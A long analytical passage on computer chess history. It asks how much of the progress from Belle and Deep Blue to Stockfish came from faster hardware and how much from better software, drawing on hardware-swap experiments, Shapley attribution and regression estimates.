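The best-known contest between the two approaches came at the third championship, in Linz in 1980. Belle and Chaos each scored 3.5 points out of 4, and Belle won the playoff game for the title. Chaos, from the University of Michigan, was by then one of the few selective programs left. It ran on an Amdahl 470 mainframe, while Belle ran on a small DEC computer with special chess circuits attached, according to Game AI Forum's *3rd World Computer Chess Championship*. Belle examined about 1,000 times as many positions a second, according to the Chessprogramming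 wiki's *WCCC 1980*. Shannon, who had first distinguished the two types of program, attended the event. A month later, Belle beat Chaos again in Nashville, where it scored 4 out of 4, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *ACM 1980*.

Marsland called the playoff perhaps the best evidence so far that "a deeper search more than compensates for an apparent lack of knowledge". He added that many people in artificial intelligence still found the idea hard to accept. His own program, Awit, searched selectively, so he had no obvious reason to favor this conclusion. Schaeffer wrote in 2001 that game programmers had quickly learned how well a little knowledge worked when combined with deep search.

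One playoff game is very little evidence, but Belle beat Chaos twice and won three of the four major tournaments from 1978 to 1980, so it was fairly clearly the stronger program. Its thousandfold advantage in speed is about ten doublings, so at Newborn's 100 points per doubling, Belle should have been about 1,000 points stronger than Chaos and scored 99.7 per cent against it. Instead, Chaos stayed level with Belle for four rounds. Marsland says that Belle won the playoff convincingly, while the Computer History Museum's *Belle vs CHAOS at 3rd World Computer Chess Championship in Linz, Austria* describes a closely matched contest. Either Newborn's figure is far too high for comparing such different programs, or Chaos's knowledge and selective search made up for most of its disadvantage in speed.

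The playoff is therefore poor evidence that knowledge was worth little, and better evidence about where the next improvement would come from. Belle's builders could add circuits and be fairly sure that it would play better. Programmers working on selective programs had to find better rules for discarding moves. In *From MiniMax to Manhattan*, Marsland and Björnsson (1997) blame this problem for the poor play of early programs.

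### Deep Thought and the difference between tournaments and matches

Hsu started building chess machines in 1985 as a student at Carnegie Mellon University. One of his goals was to see what would happen if a machine like Belle ran about a thousand times faster. He put a move generator based on Belle's design on a single chip, and people compared the resulting machine, Deep Thought, to "Belle on a chip". Deep Thought searched about 700,000 positions a second. In 1988 it reached a grandmaster-level rating, above 2650 on the United States scale, over 25 consecutive games. It won the 1989 computer world championship convincingly despite several programming errors.

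*Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess*, Hsu's slides for a talk after the rematch, plotted rating against search depth for Belle, Hitech and Deep Thought, and marked a target zone for Deep Blue further along the same line. Hsu wrote that speed appeared to be necessary, but he doubted that it was enough. Deep Thought was a grandmaster in tournaments, where it met each opponent once, but in a match a strong human player learns from the machine's mistakes and steers later games towards its weaknesses.

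In 1984 the international master David Levy played four games against Cray Blitz, a program Hsu considered about as strong as Levy. Levy exploited typical computer weaknesses and won all four. The first match between Deep Blue and Kasparov, in Philadelphia in 1996, was tied after four games. Kasparov then found the machine's weak points and won the last two. Hsu concluded that computation speed alone had apparently not been enough, and that the team should put as much chess knowledge as possible on the next chip.

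These cases support him, but less strongly than they seem to. They show that a match against a well-prepared person tests something a rating from single games does not measure. But deeper search can stand in for some rules, and the cases don't show how much extra speed would have hidden the same weaknesses.

### How Deep Blue worked

Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) describe the version of Deep Blue that played the 1997 rematch in New York. It had 480 chess chips and searched an average of 126 million positions a second during the match. Thirty computers in an IBM RS/6000 SP, a parallel machine that IBM sold for general use, controlled 16 chips each.

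Hsu explains how the machine divided a twelve-ply search. One computer searched the first four plies in software, which increased the number of positions about a thousandfold. All thirty computers then searched four more plies in software, which increased it by another factor of a thousand. The chips searched the last four plies and ran the quiescence search beyond them. The software handled less than one per cent of the positions but controlled two thirds of the depth, so the team could make that part of the search as selective as they liked without slowing the machine down.

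Deep Blue's full-width search averaged 12.2 plies in the match, which happens to be within the 12 to 13 that Thompson had guessed a contender for the world title would need. The team gave up about two plies of full-width depth so that the program could search forcing lines, in which one side has few reasonable replies, much deeper, in some cases to about 40 plies.

Two plies is a lot of depth to give up. If each ply takes four or five times as much work as the one before, searching two plies deeper takes 16 to 25 times as much. The 12.2 plies of full-width search must then have used only about 4 to 6 per cent of the effort, and the other 94 to 96 per cent went on lines the program had selected for deeper search. Deep Blue examined every move, as a Type A program does, but it spent most of its time as a Type B program would. Choosing which lines to extend also took chess knowledge.

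The evaluation function had two parts, both on the chip. The fast part took one clock cycle and covered the large, simple terms, such as the value of each piece on its square. The slow part took eleven cycles to scan the board one file at a time and scored features such as pins, pawn structure, trapped pieces and control of squares. The evaluation was detailed. Before the king castled, for example, the chip scored the king's safety in three places (castled on the kingside, castled on the queenside and still in the center) and combined the scores according to how easy it was to castle on each side and how safe each place was.

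People chose these features, and the team could change their weights in software, as it did between games in 1997. Deep Blue was therefore slightly different in the sixth game than in the first. Adaptation had favored Kasparov in 1996, but now it also helped the machine to some extent.

After the 1996 match, the team redesigned the evaluation function and raised the number of features from about 6,400 to more than 8,000. Campbell and colleagues spent most of their time between the matches designing, testing and tuning the function. The feature count exaggerates how many chess ideas the machine contained, because it includes patterns as simple as a particular piece on a particular square. A table for twelve kinds of piece on 64 squares alone has 768 entries. The added 1,600 features could represent a few dozen new ideas or several hundred.

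### The case for knowledge

The clearest argument that knowledge won the rematch appeared within three months of it, in *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997), a pair of essays. Yasser Seirawan, an American grandmaster who had commented on the games, wrote one. Herbert Simon, who had co-written one of the first chess programs in the 1950s, and the computer scientist Toshinori Munakata wrote the other, on what the match meant for artificial intelligence.

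Simon and Munakata started from the fact that Deep Blue was about twice as fast in 1997 as in 1996. They estimated that the machine's branching factor, after alpha-beta and its other methods had done their work, was four or five. The extra depth that a faster machine reaches in the same time is

extra plies = log(speed ratio) / log(branching factor)

Doubling the speed adds log 2 / log 4, or 0.50, of a ply if the effective branching factor is 4, and log 2 / log 5, or 0.43, if it is 5. Yet Kasparov and every grandmaster who watched remarked that the machine now played differently, and that its play varied with the kind of position. Simon and Munakata concluded that most of the improvement must have come from knowledge.

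They listed three forms this knowledge might have taken: a large book of openings, better scores for the positions at the end of the search, and the ability to recognize the kind of position on the board and change the weights to suit it. They thought the third was the most important, because a bishop, for example, might count for more with one arrangement of pawns than with another. They argued that human players use the same three kinds of knowledge to find good moves after very little search.

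The builders' account supports this. The builders chose to spend the year on evaluation, and the chip contained circuits that changed the weight given to king safety and pawn weaknesses with the phase of the game. Just before the rematch, Marsland and Björnsson had also predicted that effort would shift towards knowledge, since each further ply of search brought a smaller gain.

The arithmetic is weaker than it looks, because half a ply can matter. In Heinz's games with Fritz, a twelfth ply was worth 84 points, so 0.43 to 0.50 of a ply would be worth 36 to 42. At Belle's 246 points a ply, it would be worth 106 to 123. The doubling is also uncertain, because it comes from IBM's round figures of 100 million positions a second for 1996 and 200 million for 1997. The 1997 figure is well above the 126 million that the builders measured during the match. If the machine had averaged 100 million in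 1996, the speed-up would have been only 1.26 times, or 0.15 of a ply. That comparison is unreliable, though, because it uses a round figure for one year and a measured average for the other.

A more serious weakness is that Simon and Munakata measured only one of the causes. They estimated the effect of speed and attributed most of the rest to knowledge, but the rest also includes Kasparov's form, his preparation and luck. Seirawan wrote that Kasparov was poorly prepared and did not understand Deep Blue's weaknesses. Kasparov had needed four games to find them in 1996, and the team had since rebuilt the evaluation function, so much of what he had learned was out of date. Simon and Munakata also counted as knowledge the machine's ability to adjust how selectively it searched, which many programmers would call a search algorithm.

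The amount of work the team put into evaluation doesn't measure its effect either. A year's work can add 20 points or 200.

### The case for speed

Seirawan thought Deep Blue had proved that a computer could match human mental faculties through "brute calculating ability", and he cited its 200 million positions a second. The AI researcher Richard Sutton later took a similar view of the match. Seirawan also thought the defeat was inevitable, whether in 1997 or in 2007. That is a claim about a trend, based on the speed of computers, and it does not explain why Deep Blue lost by two points in 1996 and won the rematch by one in 1997.

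IBM's publicity also emphasized the machine. Simon and Munakata quote promotional literature that begins, "The power behind Deep Blue is an IBM RS/6000 SP system", before it mentions custom chips and expert knowledge. IBM sold the RS/6000 SP, but the SP's own processors searched less than one per cent of the positions. Hsu says that most of the computing power came from the chess chips, which were not for sale. The SP ran the selective part of the search and connected the chips. Hsu's slides list the results of the rematch as a first match win over a world champion, 78 million web hits and a rise in IBM's stock the next day.

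Other accounts also fit the work of the people who gave them. The grandmaster Joel Benjamin, who claimed large advances in Deep Blue's chess knowledge, was the team's chess consultant. Simon had argued for decades that people solve problems by recognising patterns and searching selectively. This doesn't make them wrong, but a claim is more convincing when it goes against the claimant's interest. Hsu, who designed the chips and could easily have claimed credit for their speed, wrote that speed had come second to knowledge in their design.

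The builders' emphasis changed over time. In the abstract of *Deep Blue System Overview*, written before either match, Hsu, Campbell and Hoane described the machine as a combination of custom circuits, parallel search engines and new search algorithms, and did not mention evaluation. After the rematch, Campbell and colleagues listed five contributions to the win: the single-chip search engine, the parallel system, the search extensions, the complex evaluation function and the use of a database of grandmaster games. They concluded that no one factor was decisive, and that the large search, its selective extensions and the evaluation function had all been critical.

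### Changing the baseline

Simon and Munakata compared Deep Blue with its own earlier version, which makes sense for explaining why Kasparov won the first match and lost the second. Hsu originally asked what happens when a chess machine becomes much faster, and Deep Thought is the better starting point for that question. Deep Thought searched 700,000 positions a second and Deep Blue searched 126 million, 180 times as many.

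| Starting point | Speed-up to 1997 | Doublings | Extra plies | Gain at 50 points per doubling | Gain at 100 points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue, 1996 | 2 | 1 | 0.4 to 0.5 | 50 | 100 |
| Deep Thought, 1988 | 180 | 7.5 | 3.2 to 3.7 | 375 | 750 |

Hsu put Deep Blue's performance in the rematch at about 2875, which is 225 points above Deep Thought's rating of 2650. But Deep Thought's rating was on the United States scale, where players' ratings usually ran higher than on the international one. If the difference was 100 points, the true gain was about 325. Even at 50 points per doubling, the increase in speed would account for more than that.

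This can't be quite right, since the evaluation function also became far more elaborate between 1988 and 1997 and presumably helped. A doubling was probably worth less than 50 points against grandmasters, as the higher figures come mostly from computers playing computers and from shallower searches. At 30 points per doubling, speed would account for 225 of the 325 points, or 69 per cent. Simon and Munakata's comparison ends with the same machine but gives most of the credit to knowledge rather than speed.

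The two answers are compatible because speed and knowledge did not improve at the same rate throughout. Speed rose about 140-fold from Deep Thought to the Deep Blue of 1996. It only doubled in the following year, when the team, having judged the search good enough, worked mainly on evaluation. Speed therefore appears to have contributed little in an account that begins in 1996, because by then the builders had mostly stopped trying to increase it.

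No single baseline is correct, because the choice depends on the question. The 1996 match is the right starting point for explaining why the 1997 result differed, but explaining how machines came to play at Kasparov's level requires a much earlier one, such as Belle or Shannon's imagined machine. A claim that speed or knowledge won the match is therefore incomplete without a baseline for Deep Blue.

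### Knowledge that hardware paid for

Even the part of Deep Blue's strength credited to knowledge depended on hardware. Its chip computed the features of a position in separate circuits at the same time, so adding a feature took up space on the chip but did not slow the search, whereas in an ordinary program it would have.

Hsu estimated that a general-purpose computer would need up to 40,000 instructions to do what the chip did for one position. At 200 million instructions a second, such a computer would search about 5,000 positions a second, while a single chip searched 2 million, or 400 times as many. With a branching factor of four or five, that speedup adds 3.7 to 4.3 plies of search depth. The 40,000 instructions include generating moves, so evaluation accounts for only part of the gain, but evaluating positions in software would still have greatly reduced a program's search depth.

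The chip also saved time by skipping the slow evaluation when the fast evaluation already showed that a position was too good or too bad to matter. At realistic depths, only about 15 per cent of positions needed the slow evaluation. It took eleven cycles each time, so it accounted for an average of 1.65 of the roughly ten cycles spent on each position. Removing it altogether would have made the chip at most 20 per cent faster.

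The slow evaluation, however, took up close to half of the Deep Blue chip's core. Without it, the same silicon might have held nearly twice as many search engines, which would have added at most half a ply of search depth. Computing the same knowledge in software might have reduced the depth by several plies.

The combination of new software and an old computer, from the example of the invented program Castor, hardly existed for Deep Blue. Nobody could have run its 1997 evaluation function at a useful speed on an ordinary machine of the time. The knowledge would add a lot of strength if measured on Deep Blue's own chips, but it might have made a PC program weaker. Simon and Munakata came close to this point when they suggested that Deep Blue might use extra speed to recognize more patterns instead of searching deeper, but most of the extra patterns took up space on the chip and no extra time.

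### Equal speed, different programs

The team also tested its program against opponents searching at roughly the same speed. In early 1997, a hardware bug limited a single chip to 7 to 14 per cent of its normal speed, about the search speed of the fastest commercial program on a 180 MHz Pentium Pro, a fast PC of the time. Hsu reports that the single-chip program won all ten games it played against two of the top commercial programs.

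He concluded with about 95 per cent confidence that the chip was at least 200 rating points stronger than they were. This is about right, because a program with a 0.74 chance of winning each game wins ten in a row about 5 per cent of the time, and if there are no draws, that chance corresponds to a lead of 182 rating points. A further 30 games, some with a faster multi-chip version, brought the total score to 38 out of 40.

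Since speed was about equal, the lead must have come from something else, and the obvious candidates are knowledge and the selective search. This makes the test better evidence than the rematch of what the evaluation function could do. But the speeds were equal only in positions per second, and the chip did far more work on each position. Even at 7 per cent of its normal speed, it did the equivalent of about 7 billion instructions a second, more than ten times what a Pentium Pro could execute. The test therefore shows that the chip played better than the PC programs when searching the same number of positions, but not that it would have done so with the same amount of computation.

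Hsu also thought the 300 to 500 points suggested by the 40 games had no bearing on real playing strength. The commercial programs had serious positional weaknesses, and the chip exploited the same ones repeatedly, as Levy had done against Cray Blitz.

The opposite comparison holds knowledge constant and changes speed. Deep Blue Jr., a version that ran on one workstation with at most 16 chips, scored better than three to one against the project's grandmasters, whose ratings averaged in the high 2500s. Hsu rated it at 2700 or above. The full machine had at least 30 times as many chips, or 4.9 doublings, and he put its performance at about 2875. At face value, each doubling of the hardware added at most 36 points. The estimate is rough, because one of the two ratings comes from six games and because a larger system keeps its chips less busy. The full machine averaged only about a fifth of its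 theoretical peak speed. Still, the estimate suggests that each doubling in 1997 was worth closer to 36 points than to 100, which favors Simon and Munakata.

The builders made a similar judgement when they chose what to do next. Hsu thought more software work could have made the system two to four times faster, which would have added between 0.4 and 1 ply, but they worked on chess knowledge instead. Their choice is evidence about where further effort would help most, because they knew the machine well, but they did not test the alternative.

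Deep Blue's builders could have come close to a proper test. The weights of the features were adjustable in software, so they could have set the new features to zero, restored the old weights on the rest, and had the two versions play a few hundred games at the same speed. The result would have measured most of what the year's work on evaluation had added. It would not have measured knowledge that changed the search itself, and the year's work might have made a different amount of difference against Kasparov than against another Deep Blue.

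### What six games can show

All the explanations assume that Deep Blue was stronger than Kasparov in 1997, but the match results alone barely establish this. Deep Blue won two games, lost one and drew three, scoring 3.5 out of 6, or 58 per cent. By the Elo formula, that score corresponds to a lead of 58 points over Kasparov, who was rated about 2815. Hsu's figure of 2875 for Deep Blue comes from this calculation, and he wrote that nobody should take it too seriously on so few games.

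With draws counted as half points, the standard error of Deep Blue's score is 0.14. A rough 95 per cent range for the score is 0.31 to 0.86, so Deep Blue could have been between 140 rating points weaker than Kasparov and 310 points stronger. It would have had to score 58 per cent over about 65 games to show that it was stronger.

Another way to see this uncertainty is to ask how often a machine of a given strength would win such a match. Suppose each game consists of two half-points, and Deep Blue wins each half-point independently with a probability equal to its expected score. Two equal players would then draw half their games, which is close to the 5 draws in the 12 games of the two matches.

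| Deep Blue's true strength compared with Kasparov's | Chance of winning a six-game match |
|---|---|
| 200 points weaker | 1% |
| 100 points weaker | 10% |
| Equal | 39% |
| 100 points stronger | 76% |
| 200 points stronger | 95% |

A machine no better than Kasparov would have won about four matches in ten, and one 100 rating points weaker would have won one in ten. The games were also not independent. Analysts soon found that Kasparov had resigned the second game in a position he could have drawn. If he had drawn it and the other results had stayed the same, the match would have ended 3–3.

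The change between the two matches is no clearer. Deep Blue's score of 2 out of 6 in 1996 implies a rating 120 points below Kasparov's, and its 1997 score implies one 58 points above, a gain of 179 points. But the two scores differ by only 1.2 standard errors, and luck alone would produce a gap that large, in either direction, more than one time in five. The grandmasters' comments on the quality of its play are better evidence of improvement than the score. They are harder to turn into numbers, because a player who has just seen the world champion lose may see more understanding in the winning moves than he would in the same moves if the machine had lost.

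The same calculation shows that a component worth only 100 points would count as critical. If Deep Blue was 58 points stronger than Kasparov, its chance of winning the match was 62 per cent. Without a component worth 100 points, that chance would have been 24 per cent. The chips, the search extensions and the evaluation function may each have been worth 100 points or more, so the builders could reasonably call all of them critical without knowing how much any of them contributed.

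## Old programs on new computers: dividing decades of chess progress

The four ratings of Castor, the invented program, came from running both versions on both computers. Deep Blue's special chips made this impossible, but some old chess programs for home computers still work on new machines, so a few people have tried it with real programs. Others have used long records of ratings, which are easier to find but harder to interpret.

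### The swap design

In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2021) offered $1,000 to $10,000 to anyone who would run a convincing swap, because he wanted to know how easily people can improve software. The experimenter picks two programs from very different years, each among the best of its time. In the first match, the old program runs on a computer of its own time, and the experimenter measures how little computation the new program needs to beat it. In the second, the new program runs on a modern computer, and the experimenter measures how much computation the old program needs to win.

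The two ratios can differ. In Christiano's example, the new program might need only 1 per cent of the old computer's power to match the old program, while the old program would need 10,000 times the new computer's power to match the new one. Programmers design for the speeds they have, so a program from the 1990s may use a billion positions poorly. Christiano therefore wanted to divide progress among three factors: better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers.

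He also wanted the new program to use no more memory than the old computer had, and neither program to use opening books or endgame tables, which are databases of solved endings. These restrictions probably matter little. Hippke (2021), in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, puts the gain from the largest endgame tables at about 50 Elo points and the gain from extra memory at only a few.

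### Stockfish on a 1994 PC

Hippke (2020) had already done half of the experiment in *Measuring hardware overhang*, estimating how well Stockfish would have played on the home computers of the 1990s. A hardware overhang is computing power that people already have but that their programs do not yet use well.

Hippke estimated how strong Stockfish 8 would be on old computers without using one. He had the program play a copy of itself that had half as much time, measured the rating gap, and repeated this with the time halved again. He then subtracted the gaps from the program's full-speed rating of about 3400, and used published speed tests to work out which year's computers could search as many positions as the program did at each time limit. Stockfish searches about 71 million positions a second on a good home processor from 2021, 127,000 on a Pentium III from 1999 and 6,200 on a Pentium 75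 from 1995.

At the speed of a 1997 PC, Stockfish 8 still had a rating of about 3000. It fell to Kasparov's level only at the speed of a 486-DX4, a PC processor available in 1994. Deep Blue averaged 126 million positions a second in the 1997 match, about 20,000 times as many as Stockfish searches on a Pentium 75.

No slowed-down Stockfish played Kasparov, so the comparison is between ratings from games between computers and ratings from games between people. Two other errors have opposite effects. Self-play probably exaggerates rating gaps, in which case Hippke subtracted too much and underestimated the slowed program. But his copies also had the memory of a modern computer, which was worth roughly a doubling of speed. Neither error is likely to change the main finding, that software from 2016 could replace nearly all of Deep Blue's special hardware. By itself, the finding does not show how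 much the hardware of the two decades after Deep Blue added.

### Rebel 6 on a modern computer

For the other half of the experiment, Hippke needed an old program on a new computer. He wanted the 1997 version of Fritz, but his test software worked only with versions from 2001 onwards, so he chose Rebel 6, a program by Ed Schröder that had been among the strongest of its day. In an overnight run, Rebel lost all 1,000 games to Stockfish.

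If a program loses a thousand games in a row, it is clearly the weaker one, but the losses don't show by how much. Stockfish 13's published rating was 1,129 points higher than that of Rebel 6 on a 1994 Pentium 90. By the Elo formula, a gap that size would produce about three draws in 1,000 games, and a gap of 2,000 points would almost certainly produce none.

Hippke then rented a server and played 1,911 games between Rebel 6 and Stockfish 13. Rebel won none and drew 18, from which he estimated a rating gap of 941 points, plus or minus 63. Stockfish's rating at that speed was 3630, so Rebel's rating on the modern machine was 2689, up from 2415 on the Pentium 90. A computer about 200 times as fast therefore added 274 points, or 36 per doubling of speed, out of a total gain of 1,215. Hippke credited compute with 23 per cent of the gain and algorithms with 77.

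The games measured only the software part of this. The 274 points for hardware come from subtracting 941 from the difference between two ratings on different lists, a Swedish one from 1996 and another from about 2021. If the lists' scales differ by 100 points, the hardware gain was 174 or 374, and its share 16 or 28 per cent. The margin of 63 may also be too small. All 18 draws came in games where Rebel had White, and Hippke used no opening book, so many games may have followed similar lines. At the second run's draw rate, the first run should have produced about nine draws, so the two set-ups must have differed somehow.

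### Stockfish 3 against Stockfish 13

Before the Rebel rerun, Hippke had tried a swap over a shorter period that needed far fewer games. He used Stockfish 3, from 2013, and Stockfish 13, a 2021 version that scores positions with a small neural network. For each year he chose a good home processor costing under $1,000, and Stockfish ran about 8 times as fast on the newer one. In games at fast time limits, Stockfish 3 needed 32 times as much computation as Stockfish 13 to match it, with an uncertainty range of 30 to 35. With 8 times as much, it closed 189 points of the gap.

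Stockfish's developers, who test each version against earlier ones, measured the whole gap at 631 points. The Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL), which test many different programs against each other, measured it at 379. Hippke divided 189 points by each figure and concluded that compute explained 30 to 50 per cent of the progress.

But both figures are gaps between programs with equal computing power. CCRL adjusts its time limits so that every program gets equivalent hardware, and the developers' tests compare versions of the software. The gaps therefore measure only the gain from software, and total progress also includes the gain from hardware. If Stockfish 3 is rated 0 on the 2013 processor, it reaches 189 on the 2021 processor. Stockfish 13 on the 2021 processor is 379 points higher, at 568, so hardware accounts for 33 per cent of the total gain. With the developers' figure, the total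 is 820 and hardware's share is 23 per cent.

| How the share is calculated | Hardware | Software | Hardware's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hippke, CCRL gap | 189 points | not added | 50% |
| Hippke, developers' gap | 189 points | not added | 30% |
| Total progress, CCRL gap | 189 points | 379 points | 33% |
| Total progress, developers' gap | 189 points | 631 points | 23% |
| Doublings of compute | 3 doublings | 5 doublings | 38% |

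Hippke's 50 per cent is correct, but it measures how much of the software gap eight years of hardware could make up for.

The last row measures progress in doublings of computation instead of Elo points. Eight times the speed is three doublings, and since Stockfish 3 needed 32 times the computation to draw level, the better software was worth five. Hardware therefore supplied three of the eight doublings. This is probably the best of the five figures, because the Elo figures are inconsistent. The first three doublings raised Stockfish 3 by 189 points, or 63 each. If it drew level after five, the last two must have added 95 points each on the CCRL figure, or 221 each on the developers' figure, yet the gain per doubling normally shrinks. An error of 50 points in the 189, which is quite possible if he played about 100 games, would be enough to reconcile it with the CCRL gap but not with the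 developers'.

The result of counting doublings still depends on how much faster computers became. In the discussion under Christiano's post, Hippke guessed that compute grew about 400-fold in eight years, but he later used two processors to revise this to 8-fold. If the growth had been 400-fold, hardware would have contributed 8.6 doublings and software 5, making hardware's share 63 per cent.

With the corrected figures, the decline that Hippke reported in compute's share of progress is much smaller or absent. He found that compute explained about 50 per cent of progress over ten years but only about 22 per cent over 25, and he attributed the decline to diminishing returns from hardware. But he divided by the software gap for Stockfish, the ten-year case, and by the total for Rebel, the 25-year case. Dividing by the total both times gives 33 or 23 per cent for Stockfish and 23 per cent for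 Rebel.

When asked to run the swap the other way, Hippke slowed Stockfish 13 until it played level with Stockfish 3. This meant cutting its search from 10 million positions a move to 375,000, a factor of about 27. That is close to the factor of 32 from the original swap, which suggests that little of the progress between 2013 and 2021 came from adapting programs to bigger computers. However, the 27 comes from only ten games and could easily be wrong by a factor of three.

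### Why the order matters

The 23 per cent figure for Rebel comes from changing the hardware first, by comparing Rebel on an old computer with Rebel on a new one, and then changing the program. Changing the program first would require running a modern program on a 1994 computer, and Hippke's earlier test of Stockfish 8 provides a rough figure for that. Kasparov's rating in 1997 was about 2815.

| | 1994 PC | Computer of about 2020 |
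|---|---|---|
| Rebel 6 | 2415 | 2689 |
| Stockfish | about 2815 | 3630 |

If the computer changes first, hardware adds 274 points and software 941. If the program changes first, software adds 400 points and hardware 815, which raises hardware's share of the gain from 23 to 67 per cent. The same hardware added three times as many points to Stockfish as to Rebel. In Castor's table the two factors partly replaced each other, but here they reinforce each other, as Christiano's third factor would predict. Part of the effect may be spurious, because the rating for Stockfish on the old computer, in the lower left cell, comes from an older version of the program and a human rating scale. If that rating were 3000, hardware's share would be 52 per cent when the program changes first.

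Averaging over all the orders, as with Castor, gives what game theorists call the Shapley value, after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who proposed it in 1953 for dividing what a group of players wins together. Let R₀ be the rating with old hardware and old software, R_H the rating after only the hardware changes, R_S after only the software changes, and R_HS after both. The shares are

hardware = ½ [(R_H − R₀) + (R_HS − R_S)]

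software = ½ [(R_S − R₀) + (R_HS − R_H)]

For Rebel and Stockfish, hardware accounts for the average of 274 and 815 points, which is about 545 points or 45 per cent of the gain. Software accounts for about 670 points, or 55 per cent. If the uncertain cell were 3000, hardware's share would be 37 per cent. Counting in doublings gives a similar division. Hippke found that Rebel on a modern computer played level with Stockfish 13 when Stockfish searched one eight-hundredth as many positions. The better software was therefore worth 9.6 doublings and the hardware 7.6, or 44 per cent of the total.

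The Shapley shares always add up to the total gain, and a factor that makes no difference in any combination gets nothing. Shapley proved that no other rule has these two properties while also treating interchangeable factors alike and giving shares that add up across separate results. By convention, the rule splits the factors' joint effect equally between them, but the equal split is not measured. In the table above, the joint effect is 541 points, nearly half of the progress, and Christiano would have reported it separately.

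The shares can also depend on how the factors are grouped. Suppose a new computer, a new search method and a new evaluation function together add 300 points, but add nothing if any one is missing. Each gets 100 points. If someone counts search and evaluation as a single factor called software, hardware gets 150, and its share rises from a third to a half although nothing about the programs has changed. More factors also require more experiments. Hardware, search algorithms, hand-written knowledge and learned knowledge make 16 combinations to build and test.

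With only two factors, one match is enough to show which has the larger Shapley share. Subtracting the first formula from the second leaves

software − hardware = R_S − R_H

which is the rating gap between the new program on the old computer and the old program on the new computer. Silver (2014), in *Komodo 8*, described just such a match for ChessBase, a company that sells chess software. Two strong players had argued that faster computers were the only real progress in chess programs over the previous ten years. To test this, Komodo 8, a new program, ran on a smartphone and played one of the top programs of 2006 on a PC about 50 times as fast. Silver estimated from the result that Komodo's rating on the phone was well over 3000, and concluded that software might even have outpaced hardware. ChessBase was selling Komodo at the time, but anyone with a phone and a PC could check the claim.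 Hippke's Stockfish test agrees with it: Stockfish 3 with 8 times the compute was still two doublings short of Stockfish 13.

### Crediting software with the remainder

For most of the history of computer chess, there are only ratings and dates, with no swaps of programs between old and new computers. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) found that chess programs had gained around 50 Elo points a year over four decades. According to *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), she calculated hardware's share by applying published estimates of the gain from a doubling of hardware to the growth in computing power under Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. She credited software with the rest. Hippke's Rebel test did the reverse, crediting hardware with the remainder.

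When one part of the progress is estimated and the rest is found by subtraction, any error in the estimate carries over to the rest. The table gives hardware's share of a gain of 50 points a year under different assumptions about how many points a doubling in computer speed adds and how often speed doubles.

| Points per doubling | Doubling every 18 months | Doubling every two years |
|---|---|---|
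| 30 | 40% | 30% |
| 50 | 67% | 50% |
| 75 | 100% | 75% |
| 100 | 133% | 100% |

At Newborn's figure of 100 rating points per doubling of computer speed, software contributed nothing to the progress, or even had a negative effect. At Rebel's figure of 36 points, software contributed more than half. No single figure is right for all four decades, because a doubling was worth more to the slow programs of the 1970s than to those of 2010. Grace called the estimates "very noisy" and said only that they were consistent with hardware accounting for about half of the progress.

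She also found that Levy and Newborn's argument for 200 points per ply was circular. They had shown that the best programs gained 200 points for each extra ply that hardware made possible between 1978 and 1989, but this supports the figure only if software did not improve at all in those years. Later comparisons on equal hardware make that implausible. Rybka 1.1, the best program of 2006, was about 200 points weaker than Rybka 4.1 on equivalent computers.

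The ratings of the Swedish Chess Computer Association show how hard it can be to separate the effects of better programs and faster hardware. Its top rating hardly changed from 2007 to 2012, apart from one large jump at the end of 2008. At that time, the association moved some programs to computers with twice the processor speed and four times as many cores, and a new program, Deep Rybka 3, took first place. It was impossible to tell from this list alone which event caused the jump. CCRL and another rating list also jumped at about that time without changing their hardware, so Rybka must have caused part of the Swedish jump. The average program on the Swedish list gained 120 points, roughly the amount by which the Swedish jump exceeded the others. Grace concluded that the new program and the new hardware had each produced a large jump.

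For Go, Grace found a gain of about one handicap stone a year over three decades and again attributed around half of it to hardware. The Go programs in her data play out many sample games, or playouts, before each move. In the middle of the rating range, a program had about a 65 per cent chance of beating a copy with half the computing power. In one experiment, MoGo, a leading program in 2008, needed 64 playouts a move to match a weaker program, FatMan, using 1,024. MoGo's better software was therefore worth four doublings of playouts, though not necessarily of time, since a playout may take longer in one program than in the other. AI Impacts, a research project that hosts a summary of Grace's findings, warns that it has not updated them for developments since 2013, which include AlphaGo.

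Grace's conclusion is now a standard reference. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) cites studies of game playing and mathematical problem-solving software as evidence that algorithms have improved performance about as much as hardware has, often by the equivalent of doubling compute every one to two years. Stockfish's five doublings in eight years, one every 1.6 years, fit that range. Rebel and Stockfish's 9.6 doublings in about 26 years, one every 2.7 years, were slower.

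### What the regressions measure

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, give hardware much more of the credit than Grace does. They collected data on chess programs from Bernstein's in 1957 to Komodo 13.1 in 2019 and fitted a straight line to 31 of them:

Elo = 1,078 + 242 × log₁₀(positions per second)

Each tenfold increase in speed is associated with a gain of 242 rating points, or 73 per doubling. The fit has an R² of 0.88, which means that the ratings' squared distances from the fitted line add up to 88 per cent less than their squared distances from the average. Thompson and colleagues write that computing power explains 88 per cent of the variation in performance and leaves 12 per cent for everything else, such as algorithmic improvement independent of computing power. In their abstract, they write "performance improvements" instead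 of "variation" and give a range of 49 to 94 per cent across five fields.

An R² is a statement about how well speed predicts rating in this sample. It is not the share of progress that speed caused, because the line also absorbs anything that rose at the same time. Suppose the rating really depends on both speed and the year:

Elo = a + b × log₁₀(speed) + c × year

where b is the gain from a tenfold speed-up and c is the yearly gain from better software. A line fitted to speed alone will have a slope of b plus c times the number of years that go with each tenfold increase in speed. In the data of Thompson and colleagues, the logarithm of speed rises by 0.14 a year with an R² of 0.88, which makes 0.88 / 0.14, or about 6.3 years per tenfold increase.

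Their slope of 242 is then compatible with very different histories, which would give almost the same fitted line. Speed could add 242 points per tenfold increase while software added nothing. Or speed could add 120 points, equivalent to 36 per doubling, as Rebel gained, while software added 19.4 points a year, since 120 + 6.3 × 19.4 is also 242. In the second history, hardware adds about 17 points a year and software causes more than half of the progress.

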